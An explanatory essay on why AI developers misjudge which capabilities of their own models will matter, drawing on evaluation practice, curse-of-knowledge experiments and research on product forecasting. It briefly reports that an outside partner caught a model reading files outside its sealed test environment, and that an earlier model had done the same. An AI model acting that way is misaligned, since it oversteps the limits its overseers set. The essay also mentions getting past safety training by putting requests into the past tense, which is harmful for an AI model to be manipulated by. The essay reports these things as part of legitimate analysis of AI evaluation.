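# Why AI developers misjudge which capabilities of their own models will matter

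## What developers have to predict about their models

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, without an engineer writing out what it should do in each case. The companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, therefore find out what a new model can do mostly by trying it. Before releasing it, they decide which capabilities to test closely, which to offer to customers and which to block. A few outside testers may help, but the public has not yet used the model.

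The people who make these decisions have usually worked on the model for months, and many of them will gain if it succeeds. Their closeness to the model helps them, but it may also distort their sense of which capabilities will matter, meaning which will have large effects, good or bad, once people outside the company have the model. The direction and size of any distortion affect who should test AI models and how far to trust a developer's own account of the risks.

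### Ability, use and effect

For each capability, a developer has to estimate whether the model has it, who will find and use it, and what good or harm will follow. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, divides safety testing similarly, into a model's capabilities, people's interaction with it, and its effects on society. In the paper's example, misinformation, a test can show how often a model gets facts wrong, but whether the errors mislead anyone depends on who reads them and whether the application labels its output as synthetic. Any damage to public trust depends on factors such as whether there are fact-checkers.

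An invented capability shows what can go wrong. Suppose a new model can name the author of an unsigned text by comparing it with writing that people have signed. The team might misjudge the ability. Its testers paste in one short paragraph at a time, the model names the right person in 4 cases out of 100, and the team drops the matter. A user who supplies fifty signed emails from each suspect gets 70 out of 100. (Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and these testers did too little of it.)

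A team may correctly measure how well its model identifies authors from their writing but misjudge how people will use that ability. For example, it might expect historians to use it and build a filter that flags bulk uploads of old manuscripts. That filter would miss managers who upload anonymous staff surveys to find out who wrote them. Even a team that foresees this use can misjudge its effect. It might treat each identification as a private embarrassment for the employee and set up a complaints process, while the larger harm is that staff in many firms stop reporting safety faults. A team can also be too cautious. If it blocks the ability outright, fraud investigators cannot use it to trace forged letters.

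The importance of a capability is roughly the chance that it is real, times the number of people who will use it, times the average effect of each use. A team that estimates each factor at half its true value will estimate the importance at an eighth of its true value, which can move a capability from the top of the list of what to test to near the bottom.

In real tests, too, what a model can do differs from what its users get from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes an exercise in which the company's own science fellows tried to design an agent capable of mass harm with the model's help. The model contributed a good deal, but the fellows had to draw on their own expertise to ask questions that brought out useful answers, so someone without that training would have got less from the same model.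 Effects also vary with the setting. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of sorting documents into categories, a skill that has different stakes in criminal justice than in recommending films.

### Why choosing a test is already a forecast

A developer's evaluation team measures what a model can do and how it behaves. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lays this work out as a sequence. Before any test, the team predicts what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. It turns those predictions into measurable requirements, each with a threshold, and runs repeated tests under fixed conditions. The results help the developer decide whether to deploy the model, block it or change how much it may do on its own.

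Anthropic tested its September 2026 model in seven areas, including cybersecurity, the handling of harmful requests and general capabilities. Some tests were automated. Others were red teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model, or uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used outside evaluators for others.

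No team can try everything that users will try. Researchers have got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks. Rare behaviour is even harder to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a one in ten chance of seeing it, but if the public holds ten million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well. One of its outside partners did catch the new model, in one of thousands of trials, reading files outside the sealed environment the partner had set up. The partner then searched further and found that an earlier model had done the same on the same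 test.

To choose well which tests to run, a team must guess what each would find. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing the information a test is likely to provide against its burden, given the latest estimate of the model's risk. Anthropic reasons similarly when it omits uplift trials for some models that do not push the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. This is often sensible, but a team that starts with too low an estimate of risk may never order the expensive test that would have corrected it.

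The same kind of forecast decides which dangers a company watches at all. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, a capability gets the closest tracking if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to the harm.
- Evaluators can measure the capability.
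- The harm is severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could bring the harm about in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm strikes at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

Apart from measurability, these are all judgments about the world outside the company. Because of that criterion, a danger that nobody can yet measure rigorously goes onto a secondary list for research, however severe it might prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies' published frameworks cover much the same risks and put less emphasis on others, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual sexual imagery. The companies may each have found the right dangers, or they may have copied one another to some extent. OpenAI acknowledges that a rival's framework informed its criteria.

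Such estimates can affect how a developer uses and releases a model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI based its conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and later planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers at first.

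### Bias and noise

Estimates can be wrong because of bias or noise, which need different remedies. Bias makes estimates too high or too low on average, while noise scatters them in both directions. A set of estimates is well calibrated if it is right on average, and it has good resolution if it ranks the cases correctly and so separates important cases from unimportant ones.

Take two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Ben, who each predict what share of users will take up four abilities of a new model.

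| Ability | Actual share | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating contracts | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Planning meals | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Checking tax forms | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Fixing code | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Average | 35% | 55% | 35% |

Ana and Ben both miss by 20 points every time. Ana always guesses too high, so her calibration is poor, but her resolution is perfect, and anyone who knows her bias can subtract 20 to get the right answers. Ben's errors cancel out, so his calibration is good, but he ranks tax forms above code. A team that has the staff to study only one ability and relies on his forecasts will study the wrong one. No fixed correction would improve Ben's forecasts, but averaging them with those of similar forecasters would, provided that their errors are independent. The average of *n* such forecasts has a typical error of 20 divided by the square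 root of *n*, or about 6 points for ten forecasters. The average of ten forecasters like Ana would still be 20 points too high.

Experts can disagree widely about the same model. Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped in planning a catastrophic attack. Two thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third rated it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it provided nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

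### What closeness consists of

An insider is someone who builds, tests or sells the model being judged. Members of the project are closest to the model, followed by colleagues on other teams and then outsiders. Confidence need not rise steadily with closeness. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, discussed the idea that people who rely on a piece of technical knowledge without having produced it are the most certain of it. On this account, its producers are less certain because they have seen its weak points, and its opponents are also doubtful. If AI models fit this pattern, a model's sales staff would be surer of it than its engineers.

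However, Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), which drew on observation of and interviews with climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to spot the shortcomings of their own models. Lahsen also had trouble telling producers from users. AI companies have the same difficulty because their staff use the models they build.

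Closeness to a project combines more information, more skill, attachment to the work, and a financial or career stake, but a person can have some of these without the others. A university security researcher may have more skill than anyone on the project but almost none of the information. An investor has only the stake. An engineer who left last year and sold her shares has information that is becoming outdated, and may still be attached to the work.

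The remedy depends on the cause of the misjudgment. If the cause is a financial stake, a company can bring in testers whose pay does not depend on the launch. If it is attachment to the model, a colleague from another team may be distant enough, even with the same shares in the company. Neither change will help much when information itself misleads people, as in the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how far others know it or will find it out. A financial stake can also bias estimates in more than one direction. Staff who want a successful launch have reason to rate usefulness high and danger low, but they also have reason to warn that a model is dangerously capable, because the warning advertises its power.

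### The case for adding outsiders

The argument for bringing more distant people into these judgments has four premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

1. Insiders know more about the model.
2. Closeness also shifts their estimates in a predictable direction.
3. People further away do not share that shift.
4. Adding their judgment therefore improves the estimate.

The least controversial premise is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. They know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much of this as undisclosed. It also notes that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model. Evidence that outsiders can rank a model's capabilities as well as its developers, using only public information, would count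 against the premise. The premise is weaker for how a model will be used and what effects it will have than for what it can do, because a developer's private records contain little information about what a hospital or a fraud ring will want.

Most of the dispute is about whether developers' errors lean predictably in one direction. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim, attributing "systematic blind spots" to commercial incentives and evaluator bias and holding that internal programmes cannot overcome them. Incentives are a reason to expect a bias, but they don't measure it. It would count against the claim if, judged by what later happened, insiders overestimated how much capabilities would matter about as much as they underestimated it. It would also count against the claim if the bias disappeared when researchers compared people close to a model's development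 with more distant people who had the same information.

Outsiders might share the developers' bias. Many form their views from the developers' own announcements and test scores, and an auditor who hopes for another contract also has a stake in the outcome. If insiders and outsiders are wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, outsiders' distance has not made their predictions more accurate. Outsiders may also have a different bias of their own, which could offset the insiders' error or merely replace it.

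Averaging in an outsider's forecasts can make an insider's estimate worse, even if the outsider is unbiased. Suppose an insider's forecasts run 20 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5, while an outsider's are unbiased with a standard deviation of 40, and their random errors are independent. The root-mean-square error is about 21 points for the insider and 40 for the outsider. A simple average of the two forecasts has an error of about 22.5 points, which is worse than the insider's alone. Giving the insider four fifths of the weight reduces the error to about 18. The outsider's forecasts can therefore help, but a company has to know roughly how much weight to give them.

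If adding outsiders to a panel of insiders improved its forecasts, that would not by itself prove that the insiders were biased. *Bias, Information, Noise*, which draws on forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, presents a model that separates the effects of bias, information and noise on accuracy. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applied the model to ways of combining geopolitical forecasts. It found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also reduced bias and extracted more information. Five extra insiders might therefore help as much as five outsiders. A fair trial would add outsiders to one panel and the same number of insiders to another, then score both panels' forecasts against what happened. If the outsiders improved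 accuracy no more than the extra insiders did, the trial would give no reason to prefer outsiders, though larger panels could still be worthwhile. Counting the risks each panel names would be a poor substitute, because a panel could score well by flagging everything.

### Surprises that people remember

ChatGPT's popularity after its 2022 launch surprised OpenAI itself, and it is a well-known example of a developer misjudging its own work. Such examples are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people remember them for the surprise. If a developer made 200 forecasts about its models and got 190 right, five of the ten errors might become famous while nobody wrote about the correct forecasts. A reader who knew only the famous cases would think the developer was always wrong, even though its error rate was 5%.

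Memory can also give a false impression of which way developers err. People write articles and books about abilities that turn out far more important than developers expected, but tend to forget those that developers expected to matter and nobody used. Someone who looks only at famous cases is therefore likely to conclude that developers underestimate their models, even if they overestimate them just as often. Only a full list of forecasts written down before release, including the dull ones that came true, could show which error is more common.

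## The curse of knowledge

Economists and psychologists have studied a simple version of the developer's problem in the laboratory. They give some people a piece of information, such as the answer to a puzzle, and ask them to predict how well people without it will do. The participants didn't create the puzzle and have no product to sell, so attachment to their own work plays little part. In many of the experiments, people who know the answer still expect too much of those who don't, a bias called the curse of knowledge.

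### A model of the error

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave the effect a mathematical form. They start from a rule of probability, the law of iterated expectations. If Rosa knows everything that Tom knows and more, her best prediction of Tom's estimate is the estimate that Tom's own information supports. Her extra knowledge cannot help her predict what he will think, so she should set it aside. People under the curse set only part of it aside:

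informed person's forecast of an uninformed judgment = *w* × (informed judgment) + (1 − *w*) × (uninformed judgment)

The weight *w* measures how strong the curse is. If *w* is 0, Rosa predicts Tom's estimate correctly. If *w* is 1, she assumes he knows everything she does.

Camerer and colleagues wrote the equation for forecasts of other people's forecasts, but it can also describe forecasts of how often other people will succeed. Suppose a company adds a feature that matches a folder of invoices against a bank statement. The project team succeeds with it 90% of the time because they know to ask for one month at a time. Newcomers succeed 30% of the time. If *w*, the weight on the team's own success rate, is 0.4, the team will predict that newcomers succeed 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54% of the time. It will then prepare for 46 failures in every 100 attempts by newcomers, when the actual number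 will be 70.

The 24-point error is *w* times the gap between insiders' and newcomers' success rates. It is therefore largest for features that depend most on know-how, which can lead the team to rank features in the wrong order. Suppose insiders succeed 60% of the time with another feature, which drafts replies to complaints, and newcomers succeed 45% of the time. With the same *w*, the team predicts that newcomers will succeed 51% of the time. It ranks the invoice feature as easier for newcomers, although they do better with the complaints feature.

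### The earnings experiment

Economists had reasons to doubt that the curse would matter outside psychology experiments. People might ignore what they know if they had money at stake, or learn from their mistakes. In a market, the clearest thinkers might have the most influence on prices. Camerer and colleagues designed an experiment to test these possibilities.

First, 51 business students read reports on eight little-known companies and predicted each one's earnings per share for 1980. The reports came from Value Line, an investment research firm, and gave earnings up to 1979. Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 figure added and estimated the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the 1980 figure, because the first group had not seen it, but their estimates leaned towards it.

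The report on one company, Diamond Shamrock, suggests how this could happen. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had cost it about 30 cents a share in 1979 and would probably cost it less in 1980. That detail makes the 1980 figure seem predictable to a reader who already knows it, because $3.37 plus 30 cents is $3.67, but to other readers it is one detail among many.

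Thirty-two of the students who knew the 1980 figures worked alone and earned a dollar for each estimate within 10% of the right answer. Their estimates were still biased, and the 13 who also learned the right answer after each guess were no less biased than the other 19. The experiment had no unpaid group, so it could not show whether the reward reduced the bias. Knowing the 1980 figures seems to have caused the bias, since another 31 students who made the same estimates without them gave answers scattered around the right one, with no consistent error in either direction.

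Trading in a market did reduce the bias. Two groups of nine students, who also knew the 1980 figures, traded an asset that paid out the average prediction of students who had not seen them, so a trader who paid too much for it lost money. After trading, their estimates were about half as biased as those of the students who worked alone. Camerer and colleagues think this was because less biased traders were more active and so revealed their views to the rest. The difference in activity was small, since traders who were less biased than the median made about 56% of bids, offers and trades. The traders also came from a different university than the students who worked alone and had taken part in earlier market experiments, so trading may not explain the whole improvement.

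An ordinary planning meeting has no market price to correct people's estimates. If the people who know a new feature best also speak most about it, discussion could even strengthen the curse of knowledge.

### Choosing the wrong forecaster

A company that wants to know how customers will cope with a product may ask the staff who know it best. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) tested whether people realise that such knowledge can make a forecast worse.

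In the first experiment, 14 students each had up to ten minutes to solve a puzzle that required a flash of insight. Another 99 students, about half of whom knew the solution, predicted how long a solver would take. These 99 earned a cent for every second they predicted, but nothing if the solver finished before the predicted time. The researchers chose this rule to imitate an inventor who wants to keep improving a product but must launch it before a rival has the same idea.

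The solvers took 422 seconds on average, counting the eight who never finished as taking the full ten minutes. Students who did not know the solution predicted 281 seconds, and those who knew it predicted 216. Both groups underestimated the time, but the informed group was further off and earned less, an average of $1.46 each compared with $1.77. If the same bias affects AI companies, a company that has found a useful training method will expect its rivals to find it sooner than they do, and may release its model too early.

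Another 53 students chose which kind of predictor would determine their own pay. On average they expected the informed predictors to earn more, and 33 of them (62%) chose an informed predictor. With so few people, chance could plausibly explain both the 62% majority and the 31-cent difference in earnings, though it is less likely to explain the difference in predicted times.

The second experiment produced a larger effect. Sixty-six students watched short clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow appeared in only one of the pictures. The students estimated how many of their classmates would spot the difference without help, and could earn up to $10 for an accurate answer. Each student saw some clips with the difference pointed out in advance and others without.

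| Who was guessing | Average guess of the share who would spot the difference |
|---|---|
| Students who did not know the difference and missed it | 22% |
| All students who did not know it in advance | 30% |
| Students who knew it in advance | 58% |
| Students who spotted it for themselves | 63% |
| Actual share | 20% |

These figures give a rough estimate of *w*. Everyone who knows the difference can see it, so the informed success rate is 100%. The actual rate was 20%, so a guess of 58% implies a *w* of 38/80, or about 0.48. But students who had no advance information also guessed too high, at 30%, so part of that error has another cause. Using their guess as the baseline instead of the actual rate gives a *w* of 28/70, or 0.4.

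For one clip, the students could give up a 50-cent bonus to open an envelope that revealed the difference. Nineteen of the 66 opened it. They guessed 55% on average, and none earned anything for accuracy. Those who left the envelope closed guessed 35% and earned $1.49 on average.

People can learn from experience whose guesses to rely on. In a third experiment, 59 students repeatedly chose between informed and uninformed guessers from the clip experiment, and received whatever the guesser they picked had earned. Informed guessers cost ten cents more. From the third round onwards, the students learned after each choice how many people had spotted the difference. The share who picked an informed guesser fell from 32% in the third round to 19% in the sixth. Feedback had not improved the forecasts in the earnings experiment, but choosing a forecaster is easier because the students only had to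 notice which group earned more.

### Practised experts and tapped songs

The experts in Pamela Hinds's 1999 study, *The Curse of Expertise*, had experience with the technology, so the study is closer to spending months with a product than experiments that give people the answer to a puzzle. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, people with different amounts of experience predicted how long novices would need to learn the basics of a telephone headset, and experts did worse than people with intermediate experience. OpenSesame, a seller of online training, describes the task as saving and erasing voicemail on a mobile phone, and says that underestimates grew with expertise. The accounts differ on the device but agree on the direction of the error. If AI staff are similar, a colleague who has used a new model for a week might predict beginners' difficulties better than its designer.

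Loewenstein and colleagues also mention a finding that half of the high-tech gadgets customers return as faulty are in perfect working order. They suggest the customers could not figure out how to use them. This fits the idea that designers overestimate what buyers will understand, but some buyers may have changed their minds and wanted a refund.

The best-known demonstration of the curse is also one of the least well documented. For her 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythms of famous songs for listeners to identify. A tapper hears the tune in her head while the listener hears only knocks. In popular retellings, tappers expected listeners to identify about half the songs. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, a page of material for sermons, gives the actual result as three of 120 songs, or 2.5%. Even Loewenstein and colleagues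 cite the experiment through a later work by other researchers. The experiment illustrates the curse vividly, but estimates of the curse's size should come from better-documented experiments.

### How large the effect is

Some of the evidence for the curse of knowledge weakened when other researchers repeated the experiments. A well-known 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom used a story about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue box and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another box and rearranges the boxes, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each box first. Those who knew that the violin was in the red box gave that box a 34% chance, compared with 23% among those who knew only that the violin had moved.

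Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of this experiment with a total of 3,074 people. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original experiment. A study would need 394 people in each group to detect the smaller effect reliably, and Birch and Bloom had about 50. *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies, lists one further attempt, a student project that failed to find the effect.

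Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubt that the violin task measures the curse well. In two of their seven experiments, people who knew the violin was in a purple box gave the red box a higher rating than people who did not know where the violin was. Knowing that the violin is in the purple box should not make anyone think that Vicki will look in the red one, so something other than the curse must have affected the answers.

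They conclude that the effect may be too small to matter much in everyday life. That may be true of reasoning about a person who holds a false belief, but in the clip experiment the difference between the 58% and 30% guesses is about 0.96 on the same scale, nearly five times the effect in the repeated violin experiments. The clip task is also closer to a developer's problem, because it asks what share of people will notice something for themselves. But the experiment tested only 66 students from one university course, and the violin studies show how much a result from a small sample can shrink when the experiment is repeated. The value of *w* in one task is therefore a poor guide to its value in another.

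### When knowing the answer helps

Knowledge can improve these forecasts. Loewenstein and colleagues point to earlier research on trivia questions, where seeing the answer often helps people judge how many others will know it. If the capital of a country turns out to be a city you have never heard of, you can tell that few people would have named it. Seeing the solution to an insight puzzle makes people worse at this, because the solution then looks obvious.

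If a feature of an AI model works only when the user types an obscure command, its developers will probably realise that most people don't know the command. But if it works only when the user asks the model to list the possible causes before choosing one, the developers may find the instruction so natural that they expect everyone to think of it. On this account, developers should misjudge simple tricks more than obscure ones.

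Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, used trivia to study what happens as people learn. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 questions, saw the correct answers and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one. They did this three times. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%, while their overestimate of other students grew from 9 points to 12. They also became worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. The correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty of the questions fell from 0.55 to 0.49. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the real figures, and 0 would mean no such relationship.)

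In a second experiment, students saw the answers to only half of the questions. In the trend that Tullis and Feder fitted to the results, the overestimate for those questions grew from about 6 points to nearly 10 over the three rounds, while for the other questions it stayed below 1 point. Seeing the answers harmed calibration, because the estimates became too high on average. But it improved resolution, which is how well the students judged relative difficulty. The correlation in the first round was about 0.55 with the answers and 0.44 without them. Further repetition then reduced resolution somewhat, whether or not the students saw the answers.

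Tullis and Feder propose that resolution declined because the students lost useful clues to how hard others would find each question. This differs from a common explanation of the curse, which is that people cannot suppress what they know. When a student first meets a question, she can judge its difficulty for others by whether she can answer it and how long she takes. After three rounds she answers almost everything quickly, so she no longer has those clues. The students relied less on their own experience as it became less informative, but they had nothing better to replace it with.

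Tullis and Feder tested this by giving 352 students uneven amounts of practice with the answers to a set of questions. One group had to answer each question just before estimating how many others would know it, which drew attention to their own knowledge. The other group made all its estimates before answering any questions. The second group relied less on its own experience, but was no better at telling hard questions from easy ones. If overreliance on their own knowledge had been the main problem, this group should have done better.

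This result doesn't rule out the older explanation. Both groups still relied too much on their own experience to judge what other people knew, so a larger reduction might have helped. Tullis and Feder also leave open why estimates become too high on average.

Their account suggests why the curse is hard to cure by effort alone. They cite earlier studies in which explicit warnings about the bias, instructions to take the other person's perspective, and rewards and penalties all failed to reduce it. An engineer who has been warned can try to discount her own experience, but the warning gives her no information about what beginners find hard. She knew some of this on her first day with the model, when she got stuck herself, but she may have forgotten it since.

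### Hindsight bias and false consensus

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once it has happened. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) describes a classic study by Baruch Fischhoff. Before President Nixon visited the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of various outcomes, such as an agreement on a joint space programme. After the visit, they tried to recall their estimates and misremembered them as closer to what had happened. In other studies, people see the answer first and then say what they would have guessed without it.

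Camerer and colleagues treat hindsight bias as the curse of knowledge applied to one's past self. The curse leads an engineer to expect new users to know what she knows, while hindsight bias leads her to believe, after the launch, that she always expected users to behave as they did. This makes it harder to learn from a bad forecast, because the forecaster remembers it as better than it was. If a model causes harm after release, hindsight bias can also lead managers to blame the team for missing a danger that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

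False consensus is the tendency to assume that other people are like oneself. It doesn't require special knowledge. A designer who prefers short answers may assume that most users do too, even though she knows nothing about answer length that they don't.

The two errors are hard to separate when people discover something for themselves. In the clip experiment, the 13 students who spotted the difference unaided guessed that 63% of their classmates would do the same. They may have found it hard to imagine missing what they could now see, or assumed that others were equally observant. The second explanation does not fit the students who knew the difference in advance, because they had not spotted it themselves. They still guessed 58%. Developers learn some of a model's abilities from colleagues and discover others themselves, so both errors could affect them.

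### Two opposite errors for developers

None of these experiments tested AI developers, so applying the results to them is an extrapolation. Most of the participants were students who had known the crucial fact for minutes, while developers may work with a model for months. The curse could be stronger in developers, since they have had longer to forget what it was like to be new, or weaker, because they can watch beginners use earlier models.

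The most direct prediction is that developers overestimate how easily users will find an ability and get it to work. The invoice feature is an example. The same reasoning applies to a model's faults. Suppose staff know that a model sometimes invents references, so they check 90% of them, while new users check only 20%. If *w* is 0.4, the staff will expect users to check 48%. Because they overestimate how careful users are, the staff may decide that the model needs no warning label.

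Camerer and colleagues describe experts who price goods for a less informed public, such as wine tasters or cinema owners who see films before release. If these experts assume that buyers can judge quality as well as they can, they will charge too much for good products and too little for bad ones. Similarly, an AI company might expect customers to appreciate an improvement that only its own tests reveal.

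The model also implies that developers underestimate how new an ability will seem to people who have not used it. If staff who have used an ability for months rate it 2 out of 10 for surprise, and the public would rate it 8, then with a *w* of 0.4 the staff will predict a public rating of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6. They may then underestimate the press coverage and the number of people who will try the model in its first week. The evidence for this prediction is less direct, because participants in the experiments forecast what others would know or manage to do, not how surprised they would be. Hindsight bias offers some support, since things seem less surprising once people know about them.

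These errors push a developer's estimate of a capability's importance in opposite directions. Suppose 5 million people try a new ability out of curiosity and 30% of them get it to work, which gives 1.5 million successful users. A team that expects 2 million people to try it and 54% of them to succeed will predict 1.08 million, which is too low. If the team expects 4 million to try it and overestimates the success rate by the same amount, it will predict 2.16 million, which is too high.

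We therefore can't predict from the curse of knowledge alone whether developers will overestimate or underestimate their models, but it suggests when each error is more likely. Developers probably tend to overestimate how much people will use abilities that take practice and don't look very new, such as the invoice feature. When an ability astonishes newcomers and works the first time anyone tries it, developers probably tend to underestimate its use, because it requires little know-how that insiders could wrongly assume everyone has.

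## How well makers forecast the success of their own products

Attachment to their own work and a stake in its success can distort makers' forecasts, and the curse-of-knowledge experiments largely left out both. Makers also choose which of their ideas to pursue, and choosing can make a forecast too high even without attachment or a stake. Most research on these causes comes from outside AI and compares forecasts with deadlines, sales and audience reactions.

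### Attachment to one's own work

In the circus industry, creators devise new acts and managers decide which go into a show. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, used this division to study who best predicts audiences' tastes. He had 339 circus professionals each watch ten videos of acts and forecast how much audiences would like them, share them and support them with money. He then compared the forecasts with the reactions of 13,248 audience members.

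Creators overestimated how well their own acts would do, but they judged other creators' novel acts more accurately than managers did. In a description of the study for Stanford's business school, Lee (2016) reports that managers tended to undervalue unconventional acts, although some of these were among the most successful. Most of the managers had once been creators, so their errors did not come from a lack of creative experience.

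Circus creators judge colleagues' acts better than managers do, but they lose this advantage when judging their own acts, even though they have the same skill and knowledge of the circus in both cases. Attachment is the obvious explanation, but there are others. A creator knows how hard her act was to learn and may expect the audience to notice, which would be the curse of knowledge. She also probably submitted an act she already considered one of her best.

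In a laboratory experiment on the difference between creators and managers, Berg randomly assigned some people to think up new products and others to write criteria for judging them. Both groups then ranked four other product ideas, which he had already tested on consumers. The consumers' favourite was also highly novel, and the people who had thought up products were more likely to rank it first. Berg argues that inventing keeps people open to unfamiliar ways of succeeding, while evaluating leads them to compare each idea with past successes.

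Past success can also mislead creators. Berg found that they lost their advantage over managers if their poor ideas had succeeded anyway. INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* says more broadly that creators with a strong record were especially bad judges, probably because of overconfidence. A developer whose last model was an unexpected hit might be similarly misled.

People can overrate their work as a whole and still misjudge which part is best. In five other experiments, Berg asked participants to rank their own rough ideas before developing them. They tended to rank their most promising idea too low, and the idea they ranked second usually turned out best. An AI team could likewise overrate its model overall and still promote the wrong ability.

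The American Marketing Association's *One Thing to Avoid During New Product Screening* describes research in which managers who considered customers' needs often pictured people using the product. Picturing this made them too optimistic, even about a flawed product that would not have met those needs. Managers who tried harder to be accurate were more prone to the error.

### The claim of a ninefold gap

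Gourville (2006) argues in *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers* that buyers overvalue what they already have by a factor of about three. Developers who have worked on an innovation for months come to treat it as normal, so they also overvalue its benefits by a factor of three. Multiplying the two gives a ninefold mismatch between what developers think customers want and what customers actually want.

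Of Gourville's two factors of three, only the one for buyers rests on measurements. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a coffee mug, and these owners wanted $7.12 on average to sell it. People who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Experiments with lottery tickets, hunting licences and wine have found that owners ask two to four times what others will pay. Gourville cites no such measurement for developers and applies the factor to them by analogy. The figure of nine is the product of the two factors, and no study has measured it.

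The analogy is also loose. A mug owner gives up her mug when she sells it, whereas a developer gives up nothing by forecasting low sales. Mug prices reflect what people want for themselves, while a developer has to predict what other people will want. Even the direction of the buyers' error is in dispute. *The Psychology of Intuitive Forecasts of New Product Utility*, a review of research on how people predict their own future preferences, predicts that consumers will overvalue new technology and buy too much of it.

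Gourville's examples include some large forecasting errors. Segway sold 6,000 electric scooters in the 18 months after launch, against forecasts of 50,000 to 100,000. But Segway is famous because it disappointed people, so it is weak evidence of how large such errors usually are. High failure rates are not much better as evidence. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Great New Products Fail* reports that a national retailer was still selling only 40% of almost 9,000 new products three years later. But a company that launches ten products hoping for one or two successes has not misjudged anything if eight fail.

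Gourville also argues that resistance depends on how much a product requires people to change their habits. Google's search engine gave better results through a familiar kind of page, so people took to it quickly. By the same reasoning, a new ability in a chatbot that people already use should meet little resistance, and its developers' enthusiastic forecasts may be more accurate than Segway's were.

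### Betting on Google's goals

Companies sometimes ask employees to bet on the company's own plans, which leaves a record of forecasts that researchers can check. Google ran one of the largest of these prediction markets. Each quarter, it gave every employee who wanted to take part the same amount of a play currency called the Gooble. Each market covered a question, such as whether a team would finish a product on time, and offered a security for each possible answer. A security paid one Gooble if its answer was right and nothing otherwise.

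If the "yes" security costs 0.50 Goobles and an employee thinks the team has a 70% chance of finishing on time, she expects to gain 0.20 Goobles on each one she buys. As she and others who agree buy, the price rises, and people who think it is too high sell. The price therefore serves as the group's estimate of the probability. At the end of the quarter, Google turned the Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, which gave traders a modest reason to bet on what they believed.

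*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) examines Google's prediction markets, in which 1,465 employees made 70,706 trades between April 2005 and September 2007. In markets with two possible outcomes, one of them better for Google, the better outcome had an average price of 46% but happened only about 20% of the time, so buyers lost 26 points on average.

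Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, broke this optimism down by subject.

| Subject | Number of markets | Average error in the price of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing projects on schedule | 38 | 24 points too high |
| Product quality | 22 | 8.5 points too high (could be chance) |
| Demand for products | 51 | 4 points too high (could be chance) |
| News from outside Google | 42 | 11 points too low |

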